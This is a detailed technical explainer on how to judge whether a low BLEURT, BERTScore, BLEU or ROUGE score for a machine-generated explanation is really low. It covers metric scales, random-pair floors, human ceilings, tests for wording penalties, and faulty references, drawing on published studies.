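In translation, other learned metrics have replaced BLEURT. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues used nine established metrics, including BLEU and BERTScore but not BLEURT, as baselines for the 2025 contest (*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, 2025). The learned baselines included COMET-22, which compares the candidate with both the reference and the source sentence, and CometKiwi, which Lavie and colleagues describe as similar to BLEURT except that it uses the source instead of the reference. Google entered MetricX-25, which builds on a language model with 12 billion parameters (*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, 2025). Other teams prompted a large language model to grade the translations.

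In 2025, large language models were best at ranking whole translation systems, but for single passages the three top groups consisted of BERTScore, YiSi-1, which also compares embeddings, and chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters. None of these three is trained on ratings. Trained metrics that had done well in recent years ranked below them. Lavie and colleagues call this result surprising and say that it needs further analysis. The 2025 passages were longer and deliberately harder than in earlier years, and they covered many new languages, so the trained metrics may have done worse because the passages were so different from their training data. Explanations would also be very different from BLEURT's training data.

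The trend towards grading without a reference has continued in 2026. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes a system, entered in that year's translation contest, that prompts OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to score each translation against its source, and compares it with CometKiwi and a newer version of COMET. To grade explanations this way, a prompted language model could be given the question and the material to be explained in place of the source. Replacing BLEURT with COMET-22 would not achieve the same thing. COMET-22 accepts a source text, but it learned to compare that text with its translation, using ratings from the same series of translation contests as BLEURT's.

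## Checking whether a score is low for its scale

To tell whether a BLEURT or BERTScore result is low, one has to know what scores the same metric, with the same settings, gives to other texts for the same task, such as an unrelated explanation or one written by a second person. Both metrics often produce numbers that look like marks out of 1, but 0.9 is not necessarily excellent and 0.4 is not necessarily a fail. Their scales lack the fixed meaning of an exam mark, where 0 stands for a blank paper and full marks for a paper without mistakes.

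### BLEURT's range depends on the checkpoint

BLEURT's last step is a weighted sum, and nothing in it keeps the result between 0 and 1. The range depends on the ratings that a checkpoint learned to predict. According to *bleurt zh*, a copy of the software with an earlier version of Google's documentation, the older checkpoints imitate WMT ratings that are standardised for each rater:

standardised rating = (rating − the rater's average) ÷ the rater's standard deviation

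The standard deviation measures how widely a rater's scores are spread. Suppose a rater gives translations 70 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 20. A translation this rater scores at 60 has a standardised rating of −0.5, although the rater thought it fairly good. A negative score from an older checkpoint therefore means roughly "worse than the average translation in the training data". Averages for whole systems can be negative too. *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (Schuff, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports negative averages for all eleven models tested on a set of short explanations. The earlier documentation recommends comparing scores rather than interpreting their absolute values.

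Google Research describes BLEURT-20 scores as roughly between 0 and 1, sometimes slightly outside, where 0 means a random output and 1 a perfect one. The two ends of this scale come from artificial training pairs, which used random tokens for 0 and exact copies for 1. A fluent explanation of something else may therefore score above 0, and a correct explanation worded differently from the reference will normally score below 1. The documentation doesn't specify where in this range a good explanation should fall.

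### BERTScore's narrow band

BERTScore can in theory take any value from −1 to 1, like the cosine similarities it averages, but its values usually fall in a narrow range near the top. *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note by the metric's developers, says that scores computed with RoBERTa-large are often between 0.85 and 0.95. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the geometry of the embeddings causes this. If a model's vectors all point in broadly the same direction, even unrelated words have a high cosine similarity.

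This makes it easy to overrate a BERTScore. *YESciEval* (2025), a study of answers to scientific questions, interprets scores near 0.9 as high semantic similarity. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports 0.909 for most of one family of explanation generators. That study uses the scores mainly to compare methods, which is still possible within the narrow band, but 0.909 alone doesn't show that an explanation is close to its reference.

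The developers' remedy is to rescale the score:

rescaled score = (score − b) ÷ (1 − b)

The baseline b is the average BERTScore of randomly paired sentences from a large collection of web text. These pairs have almost nothing in common, and their BLEU is around zero. After rescaling, a typical random pair scores 0 and a perfect match still scores 1. Each language, embedding model and layer has its own baseline, as do precision, recall and F1.

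Rescaling lowered the average score for a set of German-to-English translations from 2018 from 0.9311 to 0.5758. These averages imply a baseline of about 0.8376, since (0.9311 − 0.8376) ÷ (1 − 0.8376) is 0.576. With that baseline, a raw score of 0.909 becomes about 0.44, and a raw difference of 0.01 between two systems becomes about 0.06.

Rescaling stretches the scale but adds no information. Every text keeps its rank, and the correlation with human judgements stays the same. A rescaled score is negative when a pair matches less well than the average random pair.

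### A floor from random pairs

Scoring each reference explanation against a randomly chosen reference for another item gives a more realistic floor than scoring random web sentences against each other. Two explanations from the same dataset usually have a similar length, style and vocabulary even if they explain different things, so they score higher than two sentences from unrelated websites.

Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026), in *ProBel*, measured this floor for explanations of why a news sentence or social media post does or doesn't contain propaganda. On BERTScore without rescaling, random pairs in the same language scored 0.58 in Arabic and 0.63 in English. A language model given only instructions scored 0.657 in English. This is only 0.03 above the floor, or about 7% of the way from the floor to a perfect match, though the score looks respectable on its own. After training on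 the dataset, the model scored 0.718, which is 0.09 above the floor. The 0.03 gap is small, but with thousands of test items it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The floors also allow a comparison between the two languages. The trained model scored about 0.09 above the floor in both, although its raw score was lower in Arabic (0.663) than in English (0.718). The raw scores are not directly comparable because Kmainasi and colleagues used a different BERT model for each language. OpenAI's o1 model wrote the references in this dataset, working from human labels. Explanations by a single model are probably more alike than explanations by many people, which would raise the floor.

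The model without training answered every Arabic item in English and scored 0.381, far below the floor. With five worked examples in the prompt, it answered only 2% of items in English, and its score rose to 0.626. So when a score is below the floor, it makes sense to check for a technical fault before judging the content. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) lists empty outputs and outputs in the wrong language among the things that make the translation metric COMET behave unexpectedly. Another possible fault is a file in which the candidates and references are misaligned.

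*RECOM* (2026), a study of metrics for answers to questions on Reddit, shows that rescaled scores still need to be compared with a floor. The models' raw BERTScores ranged from 0.853 to 0.866, and answers paired with the wrong question scored 0.842. Rescaling widened the models' range to 0.198–0.266, but the mismatched answers still scored 0.138 rather than 0. The study recommends reporting the random baseline alongside the rescaled scores.

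A metric can score good texts well above its floor and still be unable to rank them. In the same study, the cosine similarity of whole-text embeddings separated real answers from mismatched ones by more than two standard deviations, but separated different models' answers by less than a tenth of one, so it could detect little more than whether an answer was about the right question.

For a single explanation, the spread of the random scores matters as well as their average. *Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry* (2026), a study that reconstructs text from brain recordings, generates 200 random texts for each test text and reports

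z = (score − average random score) ÷ standard deviation of the random scores

If random pairs averaged 0.63 with a standard deviation of 0.03 (an invented figure), a candidate scoring 0.657 would have a z-score of 0.9, and many unrelated explanations would score at least as high.

### A ceiling from two people's explanations

The maximum score of 1 is an unrealistic standard because two people hardly ever write the same explanation. A better standard is the score one person's explanation gets when another person's is the reference.

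*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) introduces a dataset of human-written explanations and reports a BLEU score for them. Each item has two sentences and a label for whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and the explanations give reasons why the label is right. Each test item has three explanations, and scoring the third against the first two gave a BLEU of 22.51 on the 100-point scale. Camburu and colleagues scored their models' explanations against the same two references and graded those for the first 100 test items by hand, with part marks for incomplete ones.

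| Who wrote the explanation | BLEU | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22.51 | about 90% |
| Model that chooses a label, then explains it | 22.40 | 34.68% |
| Model that explains first | 24.14 | 49.8% |
| Model that explains first, with an attention mechanism | 27.58 | 64.27% |

The figure for people comes from a separate sample of 1,000 explanations, and the one for the first model covers only the 80 items that it labelled correctly, but the difference is still large. A BLEU of 22 would be a failing mark in an exam, but it is not low for this task because people score no higher. Comparing a model's score with the human score doesn't show whether its explanations are correct, since a model whose explanations were wrong about two-thirds of the time matched the human score. BLEU ranked the three models in the right order but placed people level with the worst of them, and Camburu and colleagues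 concluded that it was not reliable for this task.

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, measured a floor and a ceiling for the ROUGE-L scores of paragraph-length explanations, on a 100-point scale. Their data came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each question has about 12 human answers.

| Text scored | ROUGE-L |
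|---|---|
| An answer to a random other question | 16.2 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer, against the other human answers | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' model | 24.4 |
| The two most similar human answers to each question | 26.2 |

No cut-off on this scale could separate good explanations from bad ones. The scores for a human explanation and a question repeated five times differ by only 1.2 points. The model's answers scored higher than the longest human answers, but volunteers who compared the two preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the model's 14% of the time.

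The "ceiling" is therefore a typical human score, and a model can exceed it. One likely reason is that a model trained on thousands of explanations learns to write the most typical one, which shares something with every reference, while each person has particular habits and interests. The Reddit figure may also be too low, because people posting there can read earlier answers and may deliberately add something different.

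The ceiling also varies between sets of items, even with the same metric and instructions. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), three people each described the image regions that activate a single neuron in an image-processing network. The average BERTScore between their descriptions differed from one network to another because some networks' example images were clearer. In e-SNLI, some items allow more kinds of explanation than others. *LiTEx* (2025) sorts the human explanations of 1,002 items by type of reasoning and finds more than one type for 61.2% of the items. The more types an item had, the less similar its explanations were. A score well below the dataset average may therefore be normal for an item with several types of explanation.

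### Placing a candidate's score

Someone with a low score to interpret can take the same measurements on their own data.

1. **Record the version and settings.** The BERTScore software prints a line such as "roberta-large_L17_no-idf_version=0.3.0(hug_trans=2.3.0)", which gives the model, the layer, the idf setting and the software versions. In an example from the *bert score* documentation, the same two files score 0.959 without rescaling and 0.759 with it. For BLEURT, note the checkpoint. For COMET, a tool called sacreCOMET generates a similar line.
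2. **Measure the floor.** Score each reference against a reference for a different item, chosen at random, and repeat this with new random pairs to see the spread. The random texts should be about as long as the candidates, because length affects many metrics. Krishna and colleagues copied the question five times precisely because longer outputs get a higher ROUGE-L.
3. **Measure the human ceiling.** If there are several references per item, take one out, score it against the rest, and then score the candidate against that same reduced set. Otherwise the candidate has the advantage of an extra reference. If there is only one reference, ask a second person to explain at least a sample of the items without seeing it. A paraphrase of the reference is a cheaper substitute, and *Scalable Scientific Interest Profiling Using Large Language Models* (2025) uses paraphrased summaries in this way. But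 a paraphrase makes the same points as the original, so it will usually score higher than an independent explanation.
4. **Score a false near-copy.** Change one word of the reference so that it becomes false, as with "planting" for "clearing" in the tree-root example. If this text scores above the human explanations, a high score on this metric is no evidence of correctness.
5. **Compare the candidate with all of these.** For a single explanation, the most useful figure is the share of human explanations that score lower.

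A published ceiling can replace step 3 only if it was calculated with the same settings as the score being checked. Schuff and colleagues calculated a BLEU of 29.01 for WT5-11B's explanations on e-SNLI, while the model's developers had reported 33.7 with other software. This 4.7-point difference is nearly as large as the gap between people and Camburu and colleagues' best model. Studies also differ in the number of references they use, and *Weakly Supervised Explainable Phrasal Reasoning with Neural Fuzzy Logic* (2021) reports results with both two and three. The BLEU of 16.443 that *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives for one method on e-SNLI is therefore comparable with the human score of 22.51 only if both were calculated with the same software and references.

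Suppose the random pairs average 0.63, the human explanations average 0.70, the false near-copy scores 0.95 and the candidate scores 0.66. If a quarter of the human explanations score below 0.66, the candidate's score is ordinary for the task and shouldn't count against it. If almost none do, the score is unusually low, and the candidate differs from the reference more than people's explanations differ from one another. It may be wrong, or it may make a good point that nobody else thought of. A higher score wouldn't prove the candidate correct, since the near-copy scores 0.95 and is false.

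## Finding penalties for wording and sentence structure

An explanation may score far below other people's explanations because of its wording, its structure or the points it makes. Wording and structure are the easiest to test because one can change them without changing what the explanation claims. If rewording alone changes the score, the metric is sensitive to wording.

### Changing one thing at a time

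An evaluator can look for penalties on wording and sentence structure by changing one feature of a text while keeping its meaning, such as by swapping in a synonym, changing the order of two clauses, making an active clause passive, shortening the text, or splitting a sentence in two. The evaluator scores each version against the same reference with the same settings, then does the same for a version with a small change that reverses the meaning. If the harmless changes lower the score more than the change in meaning does, the metric is unsafe as a check on correctness.

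The table shows the results of this test for the tree-root reference, "Tree roots hold the soil in place, so clearing trees leads to erosion." An exact copy scores 1 on both metrics, so the edit accounts for the entire drop below 1.

| Edit | Edited part | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "so felling trees leads to erosion" | 0.761 | 0.923 |
| Shorter | "Roots hold the soil in place" | 0.920 | 0.960 |
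| Active to passive | "The soil is held in place by tree roots" | 0.433 | 0.714 |
| Two sentences | "in place. Clearing trees therefore leads to erosion" | 0.623 | 0.923 |
| Meaning reversed | "so clearing trees never leads to erosion" | 0.783 | 0.963 |

Adding "never" makes the sentence false, but lowers BLEU-4 by only 0.217 and ROUGE-L by only 0.037. The passive version is true, yet it lowers the scores by 0.567 and 0.286. Swapping the two halves of the sentence lowers ROUGE-L even more, to 0.538. Every harmless edit lowers ROUGE-L more than adding "never" does. On BLEU-4, the shortened version is the only harmless edit that lowers the score less.

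These edits differ in size, so the comparison is a little rough. A stricter test replaces "clearing" with "felling" in one version and "planting" in another, so any difference between the two scores must come from the words themselves. BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L give both versions the same score. BERTScore or BLEURT should score "felling" higher, but this needs checking for the checkpoint in use. According to *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026), a well-trained BLEURT model should give "It is freezing today" a relatively high score against "The weather is cold today". This is reasonable, but the paper gives no measured score for the pair.

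One pair of sentences is also too few for a noisy metric. It is better to make the same edits to several dozen explanations and count how often the harmless edit lowers the score more than the harmful one.

Rewriting a low-scoring candidate in two ways can show whether its wording or sentence structure lowered the score. Both versions keep all the candidate's points. The first uses the reference's words wherever they mean the same thing, and the second keeps the candidate's original words but copies the reference's sentence structure. Each version is then rescored. For example, suppose the candidate scores 0.41 and human explanations average 0.60 (invented figures). If borrowing the reference's vocabulary raises the score to 0.57, wording accounts for most of the gap. If neither version scores above 0.45, the candidate probably makes different points from the reference, which rewording cannot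 test.

When testing how edits change a score, starting from an exact copy of the reference is convenient but unrealistic, because an edit can hardly raise the copy's score. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) starts from a second person's text instead. For translation, the researchers score one human translation against another, then damage the first and score it again. A metric fails if the damaged texts score at least as well on average as the undamaged ones. BERTScore precision, BERTScore F1 and ROUGE-L all failed when the damage was cutting off the end of the text. Shortening an explanation can therefore remove something essential without lowering the score.

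He et al. tested BLEURT only on translations, and it does not appear in their list of failures. However, a metric passes their tests if its score drops by any amount when the text is damaged. One test counts switching the order of sentences as damage, which does not always hold for explanations. If an explanation gives two independent reasons for erosion, either can come first, so a lower score after switching them would be an unfair penalty for structure.

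Software can produce thousands of edits, but someone has to check that the supposedly harmless ones preserve the meaning. Leiter and colleagues used three programs that automatically swap words and are meant to do this. Three of the researchers judged 240 of the edited translations and found that, on average, only about 9% had kept their meaning. "Huge step" became "massive step", which is fine, but "too early for that" became "too after for that", which should get a lower score.

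Harmful edits are easier to generate automatically because they are supposed to change the meaning. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) describes prompting three openly available language models to damage texts at six levels, from 0 to 5, and scoring the results with seven metrics, including BLEURT and BERTScore. Unlike a single reversed sentence, graded damage can show whether a score keeps falling as a text gets worse. However, the prompt has to describe every level, and the paper notes that many distinct levels are hard to define because they overlap.

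### Comparing a metric's drops with people's

Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) ran a large version of this test in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, with 34 kinds of edit, 25 metrics and six tasks, including translation, summarisation and image captioning. Their harmless edits replace words with synonyms, use contractions ("we're" for "we are") or write numerals as words. Their harmful edits include negations, antonyms and changes to names or numbers.

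Fifteen computer science graduates judged how much each kind of edit alters a sentence's meaning, from 0 for no difference to 10 for a drastic one. Sai and colleagues converted these penalties and the metric scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated:

deviation = (human score after − human score before) − (metric score after − metric score before)

Suppose that a metric drops from 0.9 to 0.8 after a negation, while the human score drops from 1 to 0.2. The deviation is −0.8 − (−0.1), or −0.7, so the metric reacted far too little. If the metric drops by the same 0.1 after a synonym swap that people consider harmless, the deviation is 0 − (−0.1), or +0.1, and the metric reacted too much. (These figures are invented. The study shows its deviations as shades in a heatmap.)

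On translations, BLEURT, BERTScore and a related metric called MoverScore lowered their scores much too little for negations, antonyms, changed names and changed numbers, which can reverse a sentence's meaning or make it false. BLEURT was also less robust than the other two to the harmless change from "2 hours" to "two hours". It did better than BERTScore on jumbled word order, where its score drops were closer to people's.

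When Sai and colleagues replaced a text with another correct reference from the same dataset, BERTScore, like the human judges, did not give it a lower score. But a metric whose scores barely change after a negation may also barely change after a harmless rewording, and such tolerance doesn't help distinguish good explanations from bad ones. The drop after a harmless rewording therefore has to be compared with the drop after a negation on the same metric. This also avoids a problem that Leiter and colleagues raise, which is that a metric with a narrow range shows small drops for every change and so compares badly with a human scale.

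### A cat for a dog

Leiter and colleagues examined the score BLEURT gave the candidate "I have a cat." against the reference "I have a dog." The score was 0.113, while an empty candidate scored −1.859. The negative value suggests they used one of the older checkpoints, where an average translation scores about 0. If so, the candidate scored slightly above average despite naming the wrong animal.

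SHAP divides the score among the words by removing words in every possible combination and averaging how much the score changes when a given word is put back. The contributions add up to the difference between the scores of the full sentence and the empty one, here 1.972. "Cat" contributed the most, although it is the only wrong word in the candidate.

SHAP gives "cat" a positive value because it compares the word with no word at all, and "I have a" matches the reference less well than a sentence about another pet. The result shows that BLEURT gives a higher score when some noun is there, not that "cat" scores as well as "dog". Deleting words to find the error in a low-scoring explanation can therefore mislead, because removing a wrong word doesn't supply the right one. Replacing the word with a correct one and rescoring is a more direct test.

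The same study also scores several rewordings of one sentence against the reference "My cat is old.", this time naming the checkpoint as BLEURT-base-128. "My cat has survived many years" scored −0.184, and the odd "My cat dates back two generations" scored 0.115. The ungrammatical "My cat lives since 17 years" scored −0.514, while the grammatical "My cat lived for 17 years" scored slightly lower, at −0.594, perhaps because the past tense suggests that the cat has died. A sentence that copied the reference's wording but named the wrong animal therefore scored higher than a fair paraphrase about the right one. The two were scored against different references, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it is the pattern that the one-change test is meant to detect.

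### How much of a score comes from word choice

Edits reveal what a metric can do, but not how much wording affects its scores on ordinary texts. Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, estimated this by regression, a statistical method that expresses one quantity as a weighted sum of others:

metric score = α × meaning + β × syntax + γ × word overlap + δ × morphology + error

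They measured the four factors for each pair of sentences as follows:

- Meaning is a human rating of how well one sentence expresses the meaning of the other, or of how similar the two are.
- Syntax compares the grammatical trees of the two sentences and ignores the words in them. The measure is 1 minus the number of operations that turn one tree into the other, divided by the combined length of the sentences. For sentences of six and four words that are two operations apart, it is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8.
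- Word overlap is BLEU-1, which ignores word order.
- Morphology compares averaged word vectors, adjusted so that words with the same grammatical form, such as two past participles, are closer together. These vectors still carry other information, so this is the least clear-cut of the four.

Kaster and colleagues standardised all the variables. A coefficient of 0.30 for word overlap therefore means that the metric score rises by 0.30 standard deviations when overlap rises by one standard deviation and the other three factors stay the same. The last column of the table, R², is the share of the variation in the scores that the four factors account for.

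They ran the regression for nine metrics on two kinds of data. The translation data came from the WMT contests of 2015 to 2017. The similarity data consisted of English sentence pairs, some with a similar meaning but a different structure. SBERT, included in the table for contrast, produces one embedding for each whole sentence and compares the two embeddings by cosine similarity.

| Metric and data | Meaning | Syntax | Word overlap | Morphology | R² |
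|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT, translation | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| BLEURT, similarity | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| BERTScore, translation | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.61 | −0.01 | 0.74 |
| BERTScore, similarity | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| SBERT, translation | 0.37 | −0.02 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| SBERT, similarity | 0.73 | −0.03 | 0.14 | −0.06 | 0.60 |

Across the nine metrics, the coefficients on translation data ranged from 0.19 to 0.48 for meaning, from 0.22 to 0.64 for word overlap and from −0.05 to 0.16 for syntax. (The paper's text gives 0.24 as the lower end for overlap, but its table lists 0.22 for SBERT.) BLEURT had the highest coefficient for meaning, and its score depended less on overlap than BERTScore's did, but its coefficient for overlap was still more than half its coefficient for meaning. If people rate two translations equally, and one has word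 overlap two standard deviations lower but is otherwise alike, the regression predicts that its BLEURT score will be 0.6 standard deviations lower.

Sentence syntax mattered much less than word choice. On translation data, BLEURT's coefficient for syntax was about a quarter of its coefficient for word overlap, and it stayed small on the similarity data, which was partly designed to vary sentence structure. If a candidate scores low on BLEURT, it therefore makes sense to try synonyms before rearranging clauses. However, the regression covers only grammar within sentences, so it doesn't show how reordering the points in an explanation of several sentences affects the score.

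The coefficients are only a rough guide to what affects BLEURT's scores. BLEURT was trained on WMT ratings, so its high coefficient for meaning on translation data may partly reflect its familiarity with that kind of data. The coefficient for overlap may also be too high, because human ratings of single sentences are noisy and good translations tend to share more words with the reference. Overlap can therefore capture some real quality that the ratings missed. The four factors also leave 43% of the variation in BLEURT's translation scores unexplained.

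Differences between metrics still help diagnose low scores. BERTScore depends heavily on word overlap, and SBERT much less. If a candidate's BERTScore is low for the task but its SBERT score is ordinary, unusual wording is a likely cause. Kaster and colleagues also found that the average of BERTScore and a multilingual version of SBERT agreed 8% better with human ratings of translations than the better of the two alone.

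### Setting a paraphrase against a near-copy

Kaster and colleagues followed the regression with an adversarial test, one designed to make the metrics fail. Each item has a sentence A, a paraphrase B that shares few words with A, and a sentence C that shares nearly all of A's words but isn't a paraphrase. A good metric should score B higher than C.

One set of 1,452 items was built from German sentences (A) and paraphrases (B) that professional translators had reworded as heavily as they could. The researchers made a third sentence (C) by shuffling the nouns in A, and machine-translated all the sentences into English. In one item, A is "Shark injures 13-year-old on lobster dive in California". B is in the passive and begins with the 13-year-old, and C has "dive lobster" instead of "lobster dive". The average word overlap with A was 0.49 for the paraphrases and 0.99 for the shuffled sentences,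 and the metrics gave the shuffled sentences clearly higher scores.

The second set came from PAWS, the collection of swapped-word pairs on which Zhang and colleagues had tested BERTScore. Here C can state the opposite of A, for instance by swapping the buyer and the company bought. On 100 items, the metrics tended to score the true paraphrase somewhat higher, though BERTScore and MoverScore scored the false sentence higher more often than SBERT did. The paraphrases had an overlap of 0.84 with A, against 0.94 for the false sentences, so relying on overlap was much less likely to mislead a metric than in the first set.

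The first set resembles the case where a generated explanation is correct but worded differently from the reference. Its shuffled sentences make the comparison slightly unfair, because a reader can still work out what "dive lobster" means, so not every C is false. PAWS is a better test of reversed meaning, and the metrics did better on it mainly when the paraphrase kept most of the original words.

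### The reply "Sure."

Examples in *Impact of Enriched Meaning Representations for Language Generation in Dialogue Tasks* (Vázquez and Torres, 2026) show that a harmless choice of words can still greatly lower a BLEURT score. Vázquez and Torres trained the language model GPT-2 to turn a list of facts and an intention, such as "inform" or "agree", into a sentence. They then selected sentences on which BLEURT disagreed strongly with LaBSE, a Google model that compares whole-sentence embeddings.

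In one example, the model described a video game correctly but added that it "is rated t (for physical)", which is nonsense. LaBSE gave the description 0.92 and BLEURT gave it 0.61, and Vázquez and Torres conclude that BLEURT is sensitive to errors that LaBSE misses. But LaBSE scores were higher on average across that dataset. BLEURT averaged between 0.58 and 0.65, depending on how the researchers presented the facts to GPT-2, so 0.61 is ordinary. LaBSE averaged between 0.73 and 0.82, so 0.92 is unusually high. LaBSE did miss the error, but nobody could have detected it from the BLEURT score alone.

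In another example, the model had to express agreement and produced "Sure." This is a good reply, but BLEURT gave it 0.09, against an average of 0.55 to 0.60 for the dataset. LaBSE gave it 0.56. The description of BLEURT's training data matches BLEURT-20, on whose scale 0 means random output, so the reply scored little better than random words. Shortness can't fully explain the low score, because "Hello!" scored 0.64 as a greeting.

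Vázquez and Torres suggest that BLEURT responds to differences in emphasis between "Sure" and references such as "Yeah" and "I totally understand". Averaging probably lowered the score too. They scored the reply against each of its 91 references separately and took the average, so references that expressed agreement in different words pulled the score down. On this dataset, average BLEU and LaBSE scores fell as the number of references rose. For explanations with several references, the highest of the separate scores is fairer, since a correct explanation needs to match only one acceptable wording.

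## Finding penalties for a different but valid focus

If rewording a candidate explanation barely changes its low score, the candidate probably makes different points from the reference. In translation, such a difference is usually a mistake because the source sentence fixes the content. But someone explaining erosion can choose which of several true causes to cover and how much detail to give, so two good explanations can each include points the other lacks.

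This problem is worse in conversation. Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, give the example of someone calling an emergency line to report a break-in. The reference reply is "When was this break-in?", but "Was anything stolen?" and "Is anyone hurt or injured?" would be just as good. They point out that word-overlap metrics agree well with human judgments of translations and captions but not of open conversation, where many different replies are right. Explanations probably fall in between, since a question about erosion rules out more answers than a conversational remark does.

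A writer can choose which points to focus on, but some omissions still make an explanation inadequate. For example, "Deforestation means cutting trees down, and erosion means losing soil" makes two true and relevant statements without connecting them, so it explains nothing and deserves a low score. To interpret a low score, we therefore need to check whether the missing points leave a gap in the explanation.

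### Science explanations matched fact by fact

Jansen, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference*, measured how much explanations lose by choosing different facts from the reference. They used WorldTree V2, a collection of about 4,400 school science questions with one reference explanation each. A reference consists of about six facts on average, taken from a shared list of some 9,000, such as "Roots are a part of a plant." The models also build their explanations from this list, and the automatic scoring checks which facts appear in both. It compares facts, not wording, so a low score reflects the choice of facts. (One model, T5-UnifiedQA, writes its own text. Jansen and colleagues used ROUGE-1 to match its sentences to the closest facts on the list, so its wording could still have some effect.)

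One question asks what will most likely happen when trees are cleared from the land, and the answer is soil erosion. The reference explanation is that a tree is a plant, roots are part of a plant, plant roots inhibit soil erosion, and removing an inhibitor lets a process happen. A model explained that erosion is wind or water moving soil, tree roots decrease it, more deforestation means more erosion, and clearing a forest means cutting down trees. The two explanations have no fact in common, so the automatic scoring rated the model's explanation neither relevant nor complete, although experts considered it both.

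In this example, "Tree roots decrease soil erosion" makes nearly the same point as the reference's statement about plant roots, but the two are separate entries on the list of facts. Some of the penalty therefore comes from how finely the list divides knowledge, not from a real difference in focus.

To find out how many relevant facts the references leave out, Jansen and colleagues had three science teachers with 8 to 20 years of experience rate 126,000 fact-question pairs. Two language models had first selected the most promising facts for each question, about 29 on average. Two of the teachers rated the facts for each question.

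| Teachers' rating | Meaning | Facts in the references | Facts not in the references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Directly addresses the topic that the question tests | 8,579 | 7,245 |
| Important | Supports the core facts or links them to the question's examples | 9,063 | 36,399 |
| Extra detail | Adds something, but leaves no important gap if missing | 2,846 | 36,962 |
| Irrelevant | Has no bearing on the question | 315 | 24,795 |

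The teachers considered 98.5% of the references' facts relevant, so the references were good. But the teachers also found about 80,600 relevant facts missing from the references, about 18 per question, and rated more than half of these core or important.

The teachers often disagreed about individual facts. They gave the same rating 61% of the time, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.46:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

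Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, which is about 28% based on these figures. Most disagreements were by one step on the scale, because some teachers preferred fuller explanations than others. Jansen and colleagues averaged the two ratings and rounded up, so a fact counts as relevant even if only one teacher thought it added anything. This makes the figure of 80,600 somewhat high, but six facts could cover everything worth mentioning only if the figure were far too high.

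Which facts counted as correct also affected which model came first. In one experiment, three models ranked the facts on the list by their relevance to each question. They were scored by mean average precision, which is higher when correct facts are near the top. When only the reference's facts counted as correct, RoBERTa came first with 0.57 and TFR-BERT came last with 0.49. When every fact the teachers had rated important or core counted as correct, TFR-BERT came first with 0.63, ahead of RoBERTa with 0.61. TFR-BERT had an advantage because it was trained on the teachers' ratings, while the other two models were trained on the references. When extra details also counted, RoBERTa was first again.

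Even the teachers' ratings did not make the automatic scoring accurate for whole explanations. Jansen and colleagues compared it with human judgements on 50 questions, using three models whose explanations were each about eight facts long. Under the automatic scoring, an explanation counted as complete if it contained every reference fact that the teachers had rated important or core. The human judges asked whether the facts led from the question to the answer without a significant gap.

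| Model | Complete, automatic | Complete, by hand | Relevant facts, automatic | Relevant facts, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFR-BERT | 36% | 72% | 72% | 93% |
| T5-UnifiedQA | 10% | 44% | 53% | 82% |
| Schema model, which fills in templates | 21% | 44% | 74% | 79% |

The automatic scoring underestimated completeness by up to 36 percentage points, and the manually judged figure was at least twice the automatic one for every model. The automatic scoring also made the schema model look twice as good as T5-UnifiedQA, though the two were equally good when judged by hand. One of the researchers judged completeness, but a teacher who also judged the explanations agreed in 89% of cases.

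Manual evaluation also confirms that some omissions matter. Gaps appeared in 28% of TFR-BERT's explanations and in 56% of those from each of the other models. Dismissing every low score as a difference in focus would have meant overlooking all of these gaps.

### When the reference is wrong or weaker

A candidate can also differ from the reference because the reference is wrong. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe features, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that respond to certain kinds of text. They prompted a large language model (an "LLM judge") to grade each description by its similarity to a reference label from Neuronpedia, an online collection of machine-written labels.

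Li and colleagues then examined 100 descriptions to which the judge had given the lowest score, 0.

| Cause of the zero | Share |
|---|---|
| Vague or incorrect reference label | 43.5% |
| Genuine error in the description | 27% |
| Feature too rarely active to describe well | 18% |
| Mistake by the judge | 11% |

One feature responded to phrases such as "rather than" and "not". The trained model correctly described these as phrases of comparison or contrast, but the reference label was about computational and algorithmic terms. The judge correctly found that the two descriptions had nothing in common, but it couldn't determine which was right because it wasn't given the text that the feature responds to. Replacing BLEU or BLEURT with a more capable judge therefore doesn't help if the reference is wrong and the judge has no other evidence.

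Li and colleagues also tested the descriptions without using the labels as references. They had another model predict from each description where the feature would be active, then correlated the predictions with the feature's real activity. The best trained model's descriptions scored 45.6 on a 100-point scale, slightly better than the 43.3 scored by the reference labels that the judge was grading them against.

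The 43.5% applies only to descriptions with a score of 0, where bad labels are bound to be common. Machine-written labels may also contain more errors than explanations by careful people. Li and colleagues also count the rarely active features as errors by the trained model, which brings the model's share to about 45%. These low scores were therefore about as likely to come from a bad reference as from a bad description.

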